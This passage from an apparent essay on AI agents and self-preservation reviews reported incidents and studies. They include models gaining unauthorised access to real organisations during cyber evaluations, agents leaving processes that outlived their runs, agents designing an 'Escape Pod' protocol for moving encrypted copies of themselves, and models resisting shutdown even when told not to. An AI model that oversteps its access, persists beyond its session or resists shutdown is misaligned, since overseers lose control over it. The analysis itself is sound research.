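Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a total of three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape, and the company found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

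In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money for a phone number, which it needed to get an email account and continue its assigned attack. It was not trying to pay for its own computing. Another model, an internal research prototype, stopped attacking once it concluded that its target was real.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* interprets the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents the same way, as cases of models concentrating on their assigned evaluations. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves and from the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, but all of it supports this interpretation.

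An agent that crosses a boundary set by people may only be fetching something it needs for a task, though the word "escape" makes such incidents sound like attempts to survive. To defend a boundary of its own, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane, an agent would have to protect what keeps it running, for instance by repairing its harness, securing its power supply or stopping someone from changing its weights.

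An agent might leave a sandbox to preserve itself, for example by copying its files to a safe place. But crossing a boundary doesn't by itself show that an agent is trying to preserve itself. In both companies' incidents, the agents crossed boundaries to get a better score or complete an exercise, and some of the Hugging Face agents damaged their own runs in the process.

### Has an agent tried to outlast its run?

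Some of the Hugging Face agents left behind small processes that collected information about the scorer and reported to the group after the agents' own runs had ended. METR also describes a later agent as the designated successor of the one that started the main message board. In both cases some of an agent's work continued without it, but neither the processes nor the successor kept the original agent running. METR did not study what agents did as their runs came to an end, when an attempt to keep running would be easiest to recognise.

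The agents in OpenLife came closer to acting to keep themselves running. After frequent wake-ups had used up most of its daily budget, an agent named sami rewrote its identity file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Masumori and colleagues also report that the agents devised an Escape Pod protocol for when an agent's host dies. Other agents would have to agree that the host was dead before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere.

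This is the clearest documented example of agents preparing to keep running after losing a host. Masumori and colleagues don't report any agent using the protocol, and they observed no attempts to bypass containment or seize resources. The agents also had information that their balance could run out, and their prompt described them as artificial life.

Ash defended itself more directly when it refused to delete its memory file, but whether it protected itself depended on who seemed to be asking. In another conversation, it deleted all its persistent files for someone posing as its owner.

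### How much does the prompt decide?

System prompts can both discourage and encourage self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed the clause against it from OpenClaw's system prompt and saw far more unprompted activity, although other changes may have contributed. The agents still didn't support themselves, so a prompt can encourage an agent to preserve itself without making it good at doing so.

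An agent that obeys a prompt may still have a norm of its own, just as a firefighter who enters a burning building on orders still wants to live. But the firefighter's body needs oxygen whatever the orders are, and the firefighter usually shows fear in other situations. The evidence that models have such a norm is much weaker, because self-preserving behaviour often appears when a prompt describes a threat and disappears when a prompt specifies how to respond to it.

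But prompts don't explain everything. The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown without any instruction to protect themselves, so training must have given them some tendency to put the task first. Grok 4 still resisted in most runs even after the user told it not to. According to BlueDot, Palisade also found more resistance when the permission to shut down was in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers usually train models to give system prompts priority.

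A better test would leave self-preservation out of the prompt. The agent would have a task it could finish whether or not it kept its server running, and it could see in its logs that the server was about to run out of credit. If agents reliably kept their servers running across many tasks and models, even when this set back their work, usefulness and imitation would be much less convincing explanations. Shapira and colleagues' agents faced real limits like this and mostly ignored them, but their OpenClaw prompts may have contained the clause against self-preservation.
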